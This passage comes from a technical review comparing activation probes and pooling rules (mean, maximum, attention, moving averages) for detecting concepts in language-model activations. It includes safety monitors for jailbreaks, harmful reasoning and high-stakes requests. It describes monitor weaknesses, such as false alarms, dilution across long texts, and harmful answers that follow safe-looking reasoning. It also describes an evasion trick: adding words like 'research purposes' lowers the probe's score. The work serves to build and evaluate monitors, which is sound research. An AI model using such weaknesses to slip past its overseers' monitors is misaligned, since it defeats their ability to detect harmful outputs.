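| Logistic regression on word counts | 88.3 | 86.5 | 85.6 |
| Best fine-tuned classifier | 95.7 | 93.4 | 89.7 |

Under cross-validation, the best probe came within 0.6, 1.2 and 3.3 points of the best fine-tuned classifier on the three topics. It was about as accurate as the embedding method, which needs a separate 8-billion-parameter model. On governance, though, the best probe was less than one point ahead of a classifier that only counts words and word pairs. That classifier also had a higher AUROC than any concept vector, so much of the evidence for this topic is in the vocabulary.

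The probe was more accurate than the model's own answer in all twelve combinations of model and topic, by 6.1 points on average. Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information the model's answers leave out. But the comparison favours the probe, because the model answered from a short definition while the probe was trained on 1,000 examples of how the experts applied their own definition.

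To check whether such gaps could be due to chance, Hazenoot and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of the test sentences and compared the methods on each sample. They also ran McNemar's test, which uses only the sentences that one method classifies correctly and the other doesn't. The probe beat the best concept vector by 0.6 to 9.2 points, 4.3 on average. The same five accuracy gaps were significant on both tests. On AUROC, eight of the twelve gaps were significant. In the comparison with the model's own answer, nine accuracy gaps and eight AUROC gaps were significant.

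### Instructions around the sentence

The gap between the probe and the concept vectors depends heavily on the wrapper, the instructions that Hazenoot and colleagues put around each sentence. They tested seven wrappers for governance on three of the models. One was the bare sentence, one added a short question, and five defined governance as accountability or oversight and gave examples such as ethics codes. Changing the wrapper changed the leading concept vector's accuracy by 7.6 to 9.0 points, depending on the model. Accuracy changed by 3.2 to 4.8 points for the last-token probe and by only 0.6 to 2.4 points for a probe that averaged over all tokens.

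On Qwen-3-8B, the last-token probe scored 82.6% on the bare sentence, compared with 76.4% for the leading concept vector. With the best wrapper, the probe scored 85.8% and the concept vector 85.4%. When each method used its own best wrapper, the gap was 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 on Gemma-4-31B. The best wrappers were chosen using the test sentences, so these scores are slightly optimistic for both methods. The results suggest that a good wrapper can bring a concept vector close to a fitted probe, but that the probe is less sensitive to the wording.

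### Does the score track how much of a text has the concept?

A user may also want to know how much of a text is about a concept. Hazenoot and colleagues built ten-sentence paragraphs in which k sentences were about the topic, with 30 paragraphs for each k from 0 to 10. They scored each paragraph as a whole and computed the rank correlation between the score and k, which is 1 if the score always rises with k.

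The mean-pooled probe had correlations of 0.82 to 0.93 across the twelve combinations of model and topic, compared with 0.41 to 0.83 for the average of the top five concept vectors, and it beat the concept vectors in all twelve. The probe using the pooling method that was most accurate on single sentences had correlations of 0.61 to 0.89 and beat the concept vectors in only seven. So the result is mostly evidence for averaging over tokens, which the concept vector method did not use. An average rises as more of a paragraph concerns the topic, but a score based on the last token or the maximum may not. The test also used the average of five concept vectors, although the leading vector alone was usually more accurate on single sentences.

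### Why the concept vectors lost

In his bachelor's thesis, *Measuring ESG Content in Financial Text with Frozen LLM Activations*, Hazenoot (2026) predicted that recursive feature machines would be the strongest of the activation-based methods. He says the opposite happened because a probe has an easier task. It only has to find some boundary between the classes, however small the gap, whereas a concept vector works well only if the model represents the concept as a strong direction. He adds that a poor wrapper makes the activations that produce the concept vector noisier and makes new sentences resemble the vector less.

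The wrapper results fit this explanation, but how the method turned vectors into scores may matter just as much. The concept-vector scores gave every layer equal weight, whereas the probe, like Beaglehole and colleagues' original detector, learned how to combine the layers. In Gao and colleagues' tests, a recursive feature machine that kept its full non-linear predictor and used one layer at a time tied with logistic regression. The datasets differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. The most direct test would give the concept vectors the same second-stage classifier as the probe.

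In this study, the fitted probe took a median of 43 minutes per model and topic on consumer graphics cards, compared with 12 minutes for the concept vectors, because cross-validation refitted a classifier many times at every layer. On a single H100, a data-centre chip, the whole procedure took about five minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with just under four for the concept vectors.

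### Steering with a fitted direction

Supporters of concept vectors can accept these accuracy results and still argue that a direction fitted for prediction may be worse for steering the model's behaviour. Hazenoot and colleagues ran no steering experiments, and they name steering as one use of concept vectors beyond classification.

Gao and colleagues steered with their probes by moving activations along w just far enough for the probe to assign the concept a probability of 0.9999. They reached this target every time, which shows little because moving an activation far enough in that direction always raises the probe's own score. In one example, steering towards hate speech instead produced the sentence "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society."

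In a better test, a language model graded film-review text from 1 to 10 for the intended sentiment, without knowing which method had produced it. Unsteered text scored 1.74, text steered with GCS scored 2.14 and text steered with RAPTOR scored 2.88. Writing quality was almost the same for the two steering methods. The effect is small on a ten-point scale, and it comes from the 160 of 300 cases in which every method gave valid text. Gao and colleagues also left difference-in-means out of the steering test, so they didn't answer the objection.

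Other studies mostly support the objection. Difference-in-means steered better than a probe's direction on AxBench, and better than partly whitened directions in Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness tests. But it failed to steer in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026), which asked Gemma-2-2B about real and invented places, people and events. Difference-in-means separated the two kinds of question perfectly, yet adding the vector made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. A direction built from the output weights for words typical of cautious replies worked better, cutting invented answers from about 70% to 40%.

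The objection is weaker for transfer between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between the activations of two models on neutral text, then used it to carry directions from one model to the other. Partly whitened probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC. Difference-in-means vectors kept 44% to 93% of the target's steering effect, less than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The test also compares detection with steering, so it doesn't show which direction is the better detector after transfer. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Hazenoot and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, so their accuracy gains apply only to new texts of the same kind.

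## The case for probes that weigh the tokens of a sequence

A well-fitted direction is of little use if the probe applies it to the wrong tokens. Suppose a user sends 2,000 tokens about gardening that include one 20-token sentence about a failing dam. The tokens in that sentence score 3 and all the others score −1. Mean pooling gives the message −0.96, almost the same as the −1 for a message only about gardening. Using only the last token gives −1 unless the dam sentence comes at the end. Taking the maximum gives 3, but a single stray token can give a harmless message the same score.

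Supporters of sequence-aware probes argue that many concepts appear at only a few places in a text, and that nobody knows in advance where. A fixed pooling rule then misses the relevant tokens or dilutes their signal by averaging it with that of other tokens, however good the concept direction is.

### Weights computed from the activations

The softmax probe is the smallest step away from a linear probe. It computes the usual token scores, sⱼ = w·xⱼ, and uses them a second time to set the weights:

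score = Σ aⱼsⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(sⱼ/φ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/φ)

The weights add up to one, and tokens with higher scores get more weight. The temperature φ sets how much more. When φ is very large, the weights are nearly equal and the result is close to the mean. As φ approaches zero, the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the weight and the result approaches the maximum. McKenzie and colleagues, who believe they were the first to use this rule in an activation probe, set φ to 5.

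Because this rule always gives higher scores more weight, it can miss evidence against the concept. Suppose three tokens describe an emergency and score 2 each, while a fourth shows that the emergency is a scene in a novel and scores −6. With φ = 5 the text still scores 1.5, because the fourth token gets the least weight even though it is the most important.

An attention probe avoids this problem by learning two vectors. The query vector q determines how much a token counts, and the value vector v determines what it contributes:

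score = Σ aⱼ(v·xⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·xₖ)

If q·x is 2 for the token about the novel and 0 for the other three, that token gets 71% of the weight and the text's score falls to −3.7.

The design first appeared as a side experiment in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested probes built on sparse autoencoders. These autoencoders rewrite an activation as a short list of active features. When the probes used the maximum of each feature over all tokens, they beat ordinary last-token probes in 19.6% of comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues then added attention pooling to the ordinary probes and selected between the pooled and last-token versions of both types. The sparse autoencoder probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%, so much of their apparent advantage had come from using more tokens.

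The value vector is still a linear direction, and the attention probe's score is the projection of a single weighted average of the activations onto it. If q is zero, every token has the same weight and the probe is a mean-pooled linear probe. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) applies both kinds of probe to a model of DNA and writes each as a weighted sum of linear token scores, with equal weights for the mean-pooled probe and learned weights for the attention probe.

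The added power therefore comes entirely from how the probe weights the tokens. A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so an attention probe can't give a text a higher score than its highest-scoring token. If no single activation shows the concept along v, better weights won't help. The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini are an exception. They pass each activation through a small neural network before applying q and v, so their token scores are not linear in the original activations. Such a probe could outperform a linear one because of the network, the weighting or both.

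### How the probe learns where to look

Training an attention probe requires a label for each text but none for individual tokens. If A is the current score of a positive text, a training step moves q in the direction

Σ aⱼ(v·xⱼ − A)xⱼ

In a positive text, the step gives more weight to tokens that score above A and less to those that score below it. In a negative text, it does the opposite. The value vector v therefore has to be roughly right before q can learn anything useful. One solution is to start q at zero, so that v first learns as it would in a mean-pooled probe. Unlike logistic regression, this fit isn't convex, so different starting values can lead to different probes.

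Rare concepts make the query harder to learn. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compares an attention probe with a matched mean-pooled linear probe on safety labels for model answers. With unbalanced classes, the attention probe consistently had a much lower AUROC, and balancing the classes helped substantially. The attention probe probably did worse because it has to learn a weighting in addition to the direction that both probes learn, from the same few examples.

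### Several heads and a term for position

A single query can look for only one pattern. Shabalin and Belrose (2025), of the research group EleutherAI, gave the probe several heads, each with its own query and value vector, and added a term for position:

score = Σₕ Σⱼ aₕⱼ(vₕ·xⱼ), where aₕⱼ is proportional to exp(qₕ·xⱼ + pₕj)

Here j is the token's position and pₕ is one learned number per head. The score is a sum over heads, so it can combine evidence from different parts of the text. One head might respond to a weapon in the first paragraph and another to a named target in the last. On Llama-3.1-8B, eight heads have 65,536 weights and eight position terms, compared with 4,096 weights for a linear probe. In Shabalin and Belrose's tests, a single head had mixed results against mean pooling, while eight heads mostly did better.

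A positive pₕ gives later tokens more weight, and a very large one turns the head into a last-token probe. The same value has different effects on short and long texts. Suppose pₕ is 0.1 and the tokens are otherwise equal. In the 24-token message about the dam, the first token gets a tenth of the last token's weight, so the whole message still affects the head's output. In a 2,000-token text, the last 30 tokens get 95% of the weight, which leaves 5% for the other 1,970.

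### Windows, moving averages and maxima

Without a position term, an attention probe gives a text the same score even if its activations are shuffled, as do the softmax probe, the mean and the maximum. Word order still affects the score indirectly because, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes, each activation already contains information about the tokens before it. But the pooling rule can't distinguish two neighbouring high scores from two at opposite ends of the text.

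The maximum of rolling means can. For a window of m tokens, the score is the largest value of

(sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁ + … + sᵢ₊ₘ₋₁)/m

over all starting positions i. With m = 1 this is the maximum, and with m equal to the length of the text it is the mean. McKenzie and colleagues' window of 40 tokens would give the gardening message a score of 1, because the best window is half about the dam. A harmless message with one stray token at 3 would score −0.9. The window removes most of the effect of the stray token but keeps much of the effect of the sentence.

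An exponential moving average (EMA) has no fixed window. Kramár and colleagues credit the EMA probe to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). It starts with an ordinary mean-pooled linear probe. When the probe is in use, it updates an average after every token and keeps the highest value:

Eⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)Eⱼ₋₁, score = maxⱼ Eⱼ

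Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives the newest token half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. The last four tokens hold 94% of the weight, so the average mostly covers far fewer than 40 tokens. The average is almost 3 by the end of the sentence about the dam, while a single stray token in a harmless message raises it only to 1.

MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues designed for long prompts, removes averaging altogether:

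score = Σₕ maxⱼ(vₕ·yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation after the small neural network. Each head takes its highest token score, and different heads may take theirs from different tokens. Attention weights become diluted as a text grows. If 2,000 ordinary tokens all have q·x = 0, one relevant token needs q·x = 7.6 to get half the weight. Among 900,000 ordinary tokens it needs 13.7, and a probe trained on short texts may never learn so large a difference. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution because extra tokens can't lower it.

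Extra tokens can raise the maximum score, however, which makes false alarms more likely in long harmless texts. If token scores were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest of 24 would average about 2 and the highest of a million about 4.9. Kramár and colleagues' other new design is a compromise that computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. They also searched for designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and refine programs. The best design it found takes both the maximum and the negated minimum of its scores, so a token with a strongly negative score can also affect the result.

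A four-token text shows how these rules treat order. The two high scores are adjacent in the first column and separated in the second. For the attention probe without a position term, q·x is 1 for the high-scoring tokens and 0 for the others. The version with a position term uses only position, with p = 0.5.

| Pooling rule | Scores 4, 4, 0, 0 | Scores 4, 0, 4, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 |
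| Softmax, φ = 5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Attention, no position term | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Attention, position term only | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Highest rolling mean, m = 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Highest EMA, α = 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

Softmax and attention weights depend on what each activation contains, while windows, moving averages and position terms also depend on its position in the sequence. Windows and moving averages give higher scores to texts whose high-scoring tokens are close together, and a positive position term gives higher scores to texts whose high-scoring tokens come late. Each of these order-sensitive rules helps only if the evidence in real texts follows the pattern it favours.

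### Scoring a text while the model writes it

A monitor often has to act before a text is complete. Recomputing all the attention weights after every new token would be slow, but Kramár and colleagues show that it is unnecessary. When a token with activation x arrives, the score A changes to

A + β(v·x − A)

where β = exp(q·x)/Z and Z is the running total of exp(q·x), including the new token. The probe needs to store only A and Z for each head, and the total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

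The same formula gives the mean when β = 1/n after n tokens, and the EMA when β is constant. An attention probe is thus a moving average in which the distance the average moves at each token depends on that token's content. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) calls probes stateful if they carry information forward from earlier tokens, and stateless if they use only the current activation. One of its stateful designs combines attention over a window of recent tokens with a recurrent summary of all earlier ones.

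### Predicting DeepSeek-R1's answer from its reasoning

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a very large gap between an attention probe and a linear one. The study used DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each probe had to predict which option the model would eventually choose, whether or not it was correct.

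During training, Boppana and colleagues cut the model's responses off at random points so that the probe would learn to predict from unfinished text. They tested it at every position in the responses to 528 held-out questions. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions within each question, averaged over questions. This measure is demanding because predictions early in a response count as much as later ones.

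At its best layer, the attention probe was 87.98% accurate and the linear probe 31.85%. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.24%, which is about chance. Chance is above 25% because the model doesn't choose the four options equally often. According to Boppana and colleagues, the linear probe does worse because the model's leaning towards an answer appears at particular tokens and can change during the reasoning, so the activation at an arbitrary position may not contain it. The attention probe can give weight to the earlier tokens that do.

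This explanation fits the strongest case for learned weights, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. At each position, the linear probe had a single activation, while the attention probe had all activations up to that point. The gap of 56 percentage points therefore combines the benefit of seeing more tokens with the benefit of weighting them well. Boppana and colleagues didn't include a linear probe on the average of the same activations, which would have separated the two. Their result shows that a single token isn't enough for this task, but not how much of the gap simple averaging would close.

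The tuning also favoured the attention probe. Boppana and colleagues trained attention probes with nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, which keeps weights small. They then reused the best combination for the linear probe instead of tuning it separately. The attention probe's accuracy ranged from 25.5% to 87.98% across the nine combinations, and with the lowest learning rate it did worse than the linear probe. The 87.98% is slightly optimistic because it is the highest of nine test scores. Tuning could have helped the linear probe too, but tuning can't recover information that an activation doesn't contain.

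No probe, however powerful, could use random training labels to predict the model's real choices on new questions. The random-label result therefore gives less support than it seems to for Boppana and colleagues' view that the probe detects an answer already present in the activations rather than working it out itself. The control does make a flaw in the evaluation less likely.

The attention probe was less accurate on other models and harder questions. On four smaller models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, it scored between 55% and 73%. For the 14-billion-parameter model, probes at most layers failed, possibly because training was unstable. Without retraining, the DeepSeek-R1 probe was 67.77% accurate on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Still, when Boppana and colleagues stopped the model as soon as the probe was 95% confident and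 used its prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU-Redux with 68% fewer tokens.

### Probes on the path of scores

Scoring a text after every token produces a path, and the path may contain evidence that its last value lacks. A harmful request might cause an early peak that later text hides. *Before the Last Token* (2026) tests this idea on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It uses hidden Markov models, which treat a text as a series of moves between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical activations. One such model describes harmful prompts and another describes harmless ones. The score compares how well they fit the n activations of a new prompt:

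(1/n)[log P(activations | harmful) − log P(activations | harmless)]

Each model has two states and uses activations compressed to 64 numbers. The method had no jailbreaks in its training data, but it caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that a last-token probe had missed on Llama, 106 of 118 on Mistral and 310 of 328 on OLMo3. These figures cover only jailbreaks the last-token probe missed, so they don't give the method's overall detection rate. Taking the maximum token score produced too many false alarms to be useful.

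Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, study the path in more detail. They used seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and two tasks, both of which used only the prompt and the model's reasoning. One was to predict whether the final response would be harmful, and the other whether the answer to a maths problem would be wrong. Their method has three steps:

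1. A small neural network transforms each activation. For each coordinate of the result, the probe keeps the highest value so far and applies a linear scorer to these maxima. Some of the scorer's weights are negative, so the score can fall as well as rise.
2. The probe does this at every second layer over much of the model's depth and combines the layers with learned weights. The result is one probability per token, and these probabilities form the path.
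3. A second classifier, a random forest, uses dozens of summaries of the path. They include its average, its slope, its largest fall, its last value, the longest run above 0.7 and the jump where the prompt ends and the reasoning begins.

These probes have between 46 and 86 million parameters, thousands of times as many as a linear probe. To measure what the path adds, Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared the second classifier with the static probe, their name for the last value of the same path.

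Before that comparison, they tested how much pooling alone contributes. On a standard test of harmful responses, probes that used one token had a mean AUROC of 0.720 across 28 combinations of model and training data. Averaging over tokens raised this to 0.913, and taking the maximum raised it to 0.925. Fixed pooling, which doesn't learn which tokens matter, can therefore recover much of what a single-token probe misses. This makes the lack of a mean-pooled baseline in *Reasoning Theater* more important, but the tasks differ, and averaging may work less well for a four-way choice that can change during the reasoning.

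The path classifier helped most where the static probe was weak. For each of the seven models, Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes on each of four harmfulness datasets and tested them on all four, which gave 112 combinations. The static probe scored below 0.70 in 34 of these, and the path classifier beat it in all 34, by 0.217 on average. When the test set matched the training data, the path classifier's gain was only 0.005 to 0.020 on five of the models, but more than 0.11 on each of the two Gemma models.

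Two features of the design make it hard to attribute these gains to the shape of the path. The first is that an AUROC well below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones. On one transfer test, the static probe for the smaller Gemma model scored 0.307 and the path classifier scored 0.802. Reversing the static probe's ranking would have given 0.693, so most of the gain needed no information about how the score changed over time.

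The path classifier also had better training labels. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the static probe on existing texts placed in a template, using the labels that came with those texts. They trained the path classifier on the model's own reasoning, labelled by how the model behaved. When they trained an ordinary max-pooled probe on the model's own outputs, giving it comparable labels, its single score did almost as well as the whole path. It averaged 0.960 over the seven models on the matching test set, compared with 0.964 for the path classifier and 0.918 for the template-trained static probe.

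The evidence from maths is more favourable but limited. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the path classifier on six of the seven categories in MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it on the seventh. It beat the static probe in 38 of 49 combinations of model and category, with an average gain of 0.063. The path gave no benefit for the five Llama and Qwen models when the classifier was trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, or the reverse. A classifier trained and tested within GSM8K gained about 0.20, but Chrabąszcz and colleagues call such results an upper limit on how well the path separates the classes, because they trained the classifier on part of the test set.

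The two tasks also shared none of their ten most important summaries of the path. For harmful responses, the top summaries mostly described where the score ended up, such as its last value, which may explain why a single score did so well there. For maths errors, they described how unsteady the score was, such as how often it crossed its own average. A developer therefore can't assume that a pattern learned for one concept will work for another.

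Chrabąszcz and colleagues were especially interested in harmful responses that follow safe-looking reasoning, because a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss them. At a false positive rate of 5%, the static probe and the path classifier each caught about 40% of these cases. The path classifier did better in six of eight comparisons, but there were too few cases for the difference to be statistically significant.

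## Whether the evidence sits in one token or across the whole text

How much a probe gains from weighing tokens depends on how many of them carry the evidence. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token text scores 10 and the other 999 score −1. The mean score is −0.99, almost the same as if every token scored −1. The highest-scoring ten-token window has a mean of 0.1, and the maximum token score is 10.

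An attention probe falls in between. Suppose q·x, the number that sets a token's weight, is 5 for the high-scoring token and 0 for the other 999. The high-scoring token then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 999), or 13%, of the weight, and the text scores 0.42. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the same token gets only 1.5% of the weight and the score falls to −0.84. The token's q·x would have to be 7.3 to keep the score at 0.42.

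| Pooling rule | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Softmax, φ = 5 | −0.90 | −0.99 |
| Attention, q·x = 5 for one token | 0.42 | −0.84 |
| Best ten-token window | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |

Dilution of this kind is one reason why Kramár and colleagues replaced attention weights with a maximum or short windows for very long prompts.

Using the maximum carries the opposite risk, because false alarms become more likely as texts get longer. If the scores of a harmless text are independent standard normal draws, as in the earlier example, the largest of 1,000 averages about 3.2. A threshold of about 4.3 would then cause a false alarm in 1% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens, 10% of those with 10,000 and 63% of those with 100,000. Real scores are not independent, because neighbouring activations share most of their context, so the rate would probably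 rise more slowly.

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens cancels noise, so it works better than taking the maximum when the evidence is spread across the text. If the concept raises every score in a 1,000-token text by 0.1, the mean separates the two classes with an AUROC of 0.99, while the maximum reaches only 0.58. If the concept instead raises a single token's score by 6, the mean reaches 0.55 and the maximum more than 0.99. The better rule changes even though the probe's direction and the noise are the same in both cases.

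### Averages, last tokens and attention on two groups of datasets

Shabalin and Belrose found such a reversal on real text in tests for EleutherAI. They trained probes on activations from three layers each of Gemma 2B and Gemma-2-2B, using two groups of classification datasets. The MOSAIC group includes jailbreak prompts, banking questions, news articles, product reviews and short biographies. The other group comes from Neurons in a Haystack, a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues. Mean pooling was generally more accurate than using the last token on MOSAIC and less accurate on Neurons in a Haystack.

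Attention probes did about as well as the better simple rule in each group. On MOSAIC this took several heads, and going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. On Neurons in a Haystack, even one head beat the mean, but eight heads were not clearly better than the last token.

That last result is surprising because an attention probe with a large enough position term becomes a last-token probe. It could therefore have matched the last-token probe everywhere, but it sometimes did worse, so a more flexible probe can fail to learn the right pooling rule even when it can represent it.

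The training method also affected the comparison. EleutherAI trained the attention probes with AdamW, which takes many small steps, and the simple probes with LBFGS, which uses the curvature of the loss to choose its steps. Mean-pooled probes were more accurate when trained with LBFGS than with AdamW. The eight-head attention probe beat the AdamW-trained mean-pooled probe on every dataset, but beat the LBFGS-trained one on most datasets, not all. A study that trains every probe with AdamW may therefore overstate how much attention helps.

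The learned weights were seldom easy to interpret. EleutherAI measured how evenly each probe spread its weights by dividing their entropy by the entropy of equal weights. The ratio is 0 if one token gets all the weight and 1 if all tokens get the same weight. It varied a lot between datasets and generally rose with the number of heads, so extra heads did not make the probes concentrate on fewer tokens. Some patterns did make sense, such as on the biographies, where the one-head probe gave most weight to words related to gender.

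Shabalin and Belrose conclude that attention probes are "mostly comparable" to whichever simple rule suits the dataset. A developer can use an attention probe to avoid choosing between the mean and the last token, or can try both on labelled validation texts and keep the better one, as Hazenoot and colleagues did with company reports. Hazenoot and colleagues suggest that the maximum did best on their social and governance topics because these topics are harder and the maximum picks up the few strong signals in a sentence. This explanation is tentative because they took the maximum of the activations, not of the scores.

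### Six pooling rules on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues compared more rules, but for a single concept. They trained six probes on activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Each used one rule: the mean, the maximum, the last token, softmax weights, attention weights or the highest mean over 40 neighbouring tokens. GPT-4o wrote the training data, about 8,000 messages of roughly 20 to 200 words in matched high-stakes and low-stakes pairs.

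The test texts came from six outside datasets and were up to 4,000 tokens long. They covered conversations with a chat assistant, tool use, medical transcripts, conversations between doctors and patients, statements about mental health, and attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these texts too, and the researchers dropped the ones it labelled ambiguous. They trained each probe three times from different random starting values.

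The attention, softmax and mean probes performed best. The attention probe led narrowly on the development data, with an average AUROC above 0.95, but softmax was slightly ahead on the test data. Only four of the six datasets had development data, so the two averages cover different kinds of text. Neither probe did much better than the mean probe. McKenzie and colleagues trained all six probes with AdamW, which may have lowered the mean probe's performance.

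Using only the last token worked badly throughout. McKenzie and colleagues say the three leading rules ranked highest because they alone use all the tokens, and whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the context that every token provides. This plausibly explains why the maximum was weak, but it explains the last token's result less well, because that token's activation can draw on everything before it. The model must have left some of the relevant information out of that activation, or stored it in a form that the linear probe missed.

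The maximum and the 40-token window came close to the leading rules on MTS Dialog, the set of doctor-patient conversations. The researchers suggest that the stakes in these conversations may depend on specific words, which would fit the single-token case above. But the test split has only 86 conversations, so an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.035, large enough to hide or create a small gap between rules.

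Hand-written examples show that a probe with learned weights can still react too strongly to a single word or dilute the evidence across a longer text. The attention probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Putting a high-stakes request after a low-stakes one, such as a request for a Barcelona itinerary, could also lower the score.

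In another example, the value vector gave a high score to the word "jammer", but the query vector gave most weight to "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the text as low-stakes. A softmax probe could not have discounted "jammer" in this way. Discounting it helps if the research is genuine, but a user could also add those words to get a dangerous request past the probe.

### Concepts that a few tokens carry

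The maximum did far better in a study of concepts that occupy only part of a text. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used datasets whose labels mark where each concept appears. The text datasets were student essays with counterclaims and rebuttals (PERSUADE), reviews of Apple's El Capitan operating system, and Reddit comments expressing emotions (GoEmotions). The researchers surrounded the Reddit comments with neutral filler so that the emotion filled only part of each text.

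They trained directions on individual tokens inside and outside the marked passages, then tried several rules for combining token scores into one score for the text. For each rule and concept, they chose the layer and threshold that did best on validation data. The results below are F1 scores for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that contain the concept with the share of texts containing the concept that the probe flags, and a perfect score is 1.

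| Direction | Pooling rule | Essays | Software reviews | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | Random token | 0.422 | 0.471 | 0.187 |
| Fitted | Last token | 0.419 | 0.452 | 0.210 |
| Fitted | Mean | 0.510 | 0.524 | 0.275 |
| Fitted | Maximum | 0.639 | 0.696 | 0.449 |
| From averages | Mean | 0.484 | 0.505 | 0.177 |
| From averages | Maximum | 0.591 | 0.525 | 0.330 |

Using the last token was hardly better than using a random one. Averaging across tokens helped, and taking the maximum helped much more. The maximum was best in 23 of the 24 combinations of the three text datasets, two models and four ways of finding a direction, and in all 24 combinations with images.

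These figures also separate the effects of the direction and the pooling rule. With the fitted direction, switching from the mean to the maximum raised F1 by 0.13 to 0.17. With mean pooling, switching from a direction computed from averages to a fitted one raised it by 0.02 to 0.10. On the software reviews, each change alone added about 0.02 but the two together added 0.19, so testing them only separately would have suggested that neither matters. A more accurate direction helped little there when mean pooling diluted its scores, and taking the maximum helped little when the direction was poor.

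The comparison is somewhat unfair to averaging, because the directions came from single tokens. Goldberg and colleagues also fitted a direction to averaged activations. Averaging before or after a linear score gives the same result, so this is equivalent to mean pooling with a direction better matched to averages. It scored 0.551, 0.580 and 0.348, closing roughly a third to two fifths of the gap between averaging and taking the maximum.

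Labels for individual tokens may also explain why the maximum worked so much better for Goldberg and colleagues than for McKenzie and colleagues, who had only one label per text. When a probe is trained through the maximum, each text adjusts the weights using only its highest-scoring token. If that is the wrong token, the probe learns from the wrong evidence. Goldberg and colleagues avoided this problem by training with labels that marked which tokens belonged to the concept. They also chose datasets in which the concepts are local, so their results don't show how often concepts are local in general.

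### Why a few tokens stand out

Most tokens in a passage that expresses a concept score in the same range as unrelated tokens. On one image dataset, even at the best depth, only about 40% of the tokens labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of unrelated tokens, and the share was generally lower on text. Goldberg and colleagues call the highest-scoring tokens SuperActivators. They detected concepts best when they set the threshold so that only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens exceeded it. With a lower threshold, too many unrelated tokens exceeded it as well.

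They explain the pattern by the way a language model's own attention works. Some attention heads move information between tokens that already score highly on a concept. If sᵢ is the score of token i, such a head changes it to

sᵢ + λ Σ aᵢⱼsⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(γsᵢsⱼ) / Σₖ exp(γsᵢsₖ)

Here γ sets how strongly the concept guides the head's attention, and λ sets how much the head adds. A token with a high score attends mostly to other tokens with high scores, so the head adds more to it than to other tokens.

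Suppose that among 100 tokens, one scores 2, ten score 1 and the rest score 0, with λ and γ both equal to 1. After one step, the scores are 2.84, 1.34 and 0.12. The gap between the top token and the next group has grown by 50%, and the gap between that group and the rest by only 22%. Over several layers, the gap between a few tokens and the others widens. If the process continued long enough, the highest scores would become equal in relative terms, but real models have too few layers and too much noise for this to happen.

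The experiments support this theory. Every concept had at least one attention head of this kind in each model tested. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, removing these heads reduced the gap between the top tokens and typical ones more than removing random heads did. The theory does not explain why some tokens score higher to begin with.

Once the researchers adjusted for text length, the top tokens were not clearly concentrated in any part of a text. A rule that favours late tokens would therefore have no advantage for these concepts.

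A set of sarcastic and sincere posts was an exception, since the maximum was best in only one of eight combinations of model and direction. Goldberg and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect a side effect of how they made the data. GPT-4o had expanded the sarcastic and sincere posts using different instructions, which could have left differences throughout the text. Even a random token reached an F1 of 0.71, which fits this suspicion. Sarcasm may also depend on how a remark relates to its context, which a single word can't show.

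When the researchers fixed the threshold so that 10% of a concept's tokens exceeded it, instead of tuning it for each concept, F1 on the essays fell from 0.639 to 0.516. The direction fitted to averaged activations scored higher, at 0.551. The fixed threshold does not account for how many unrelated tokens a text contains, so long essays may have created more chances for error.

### False alarms on technical conversations

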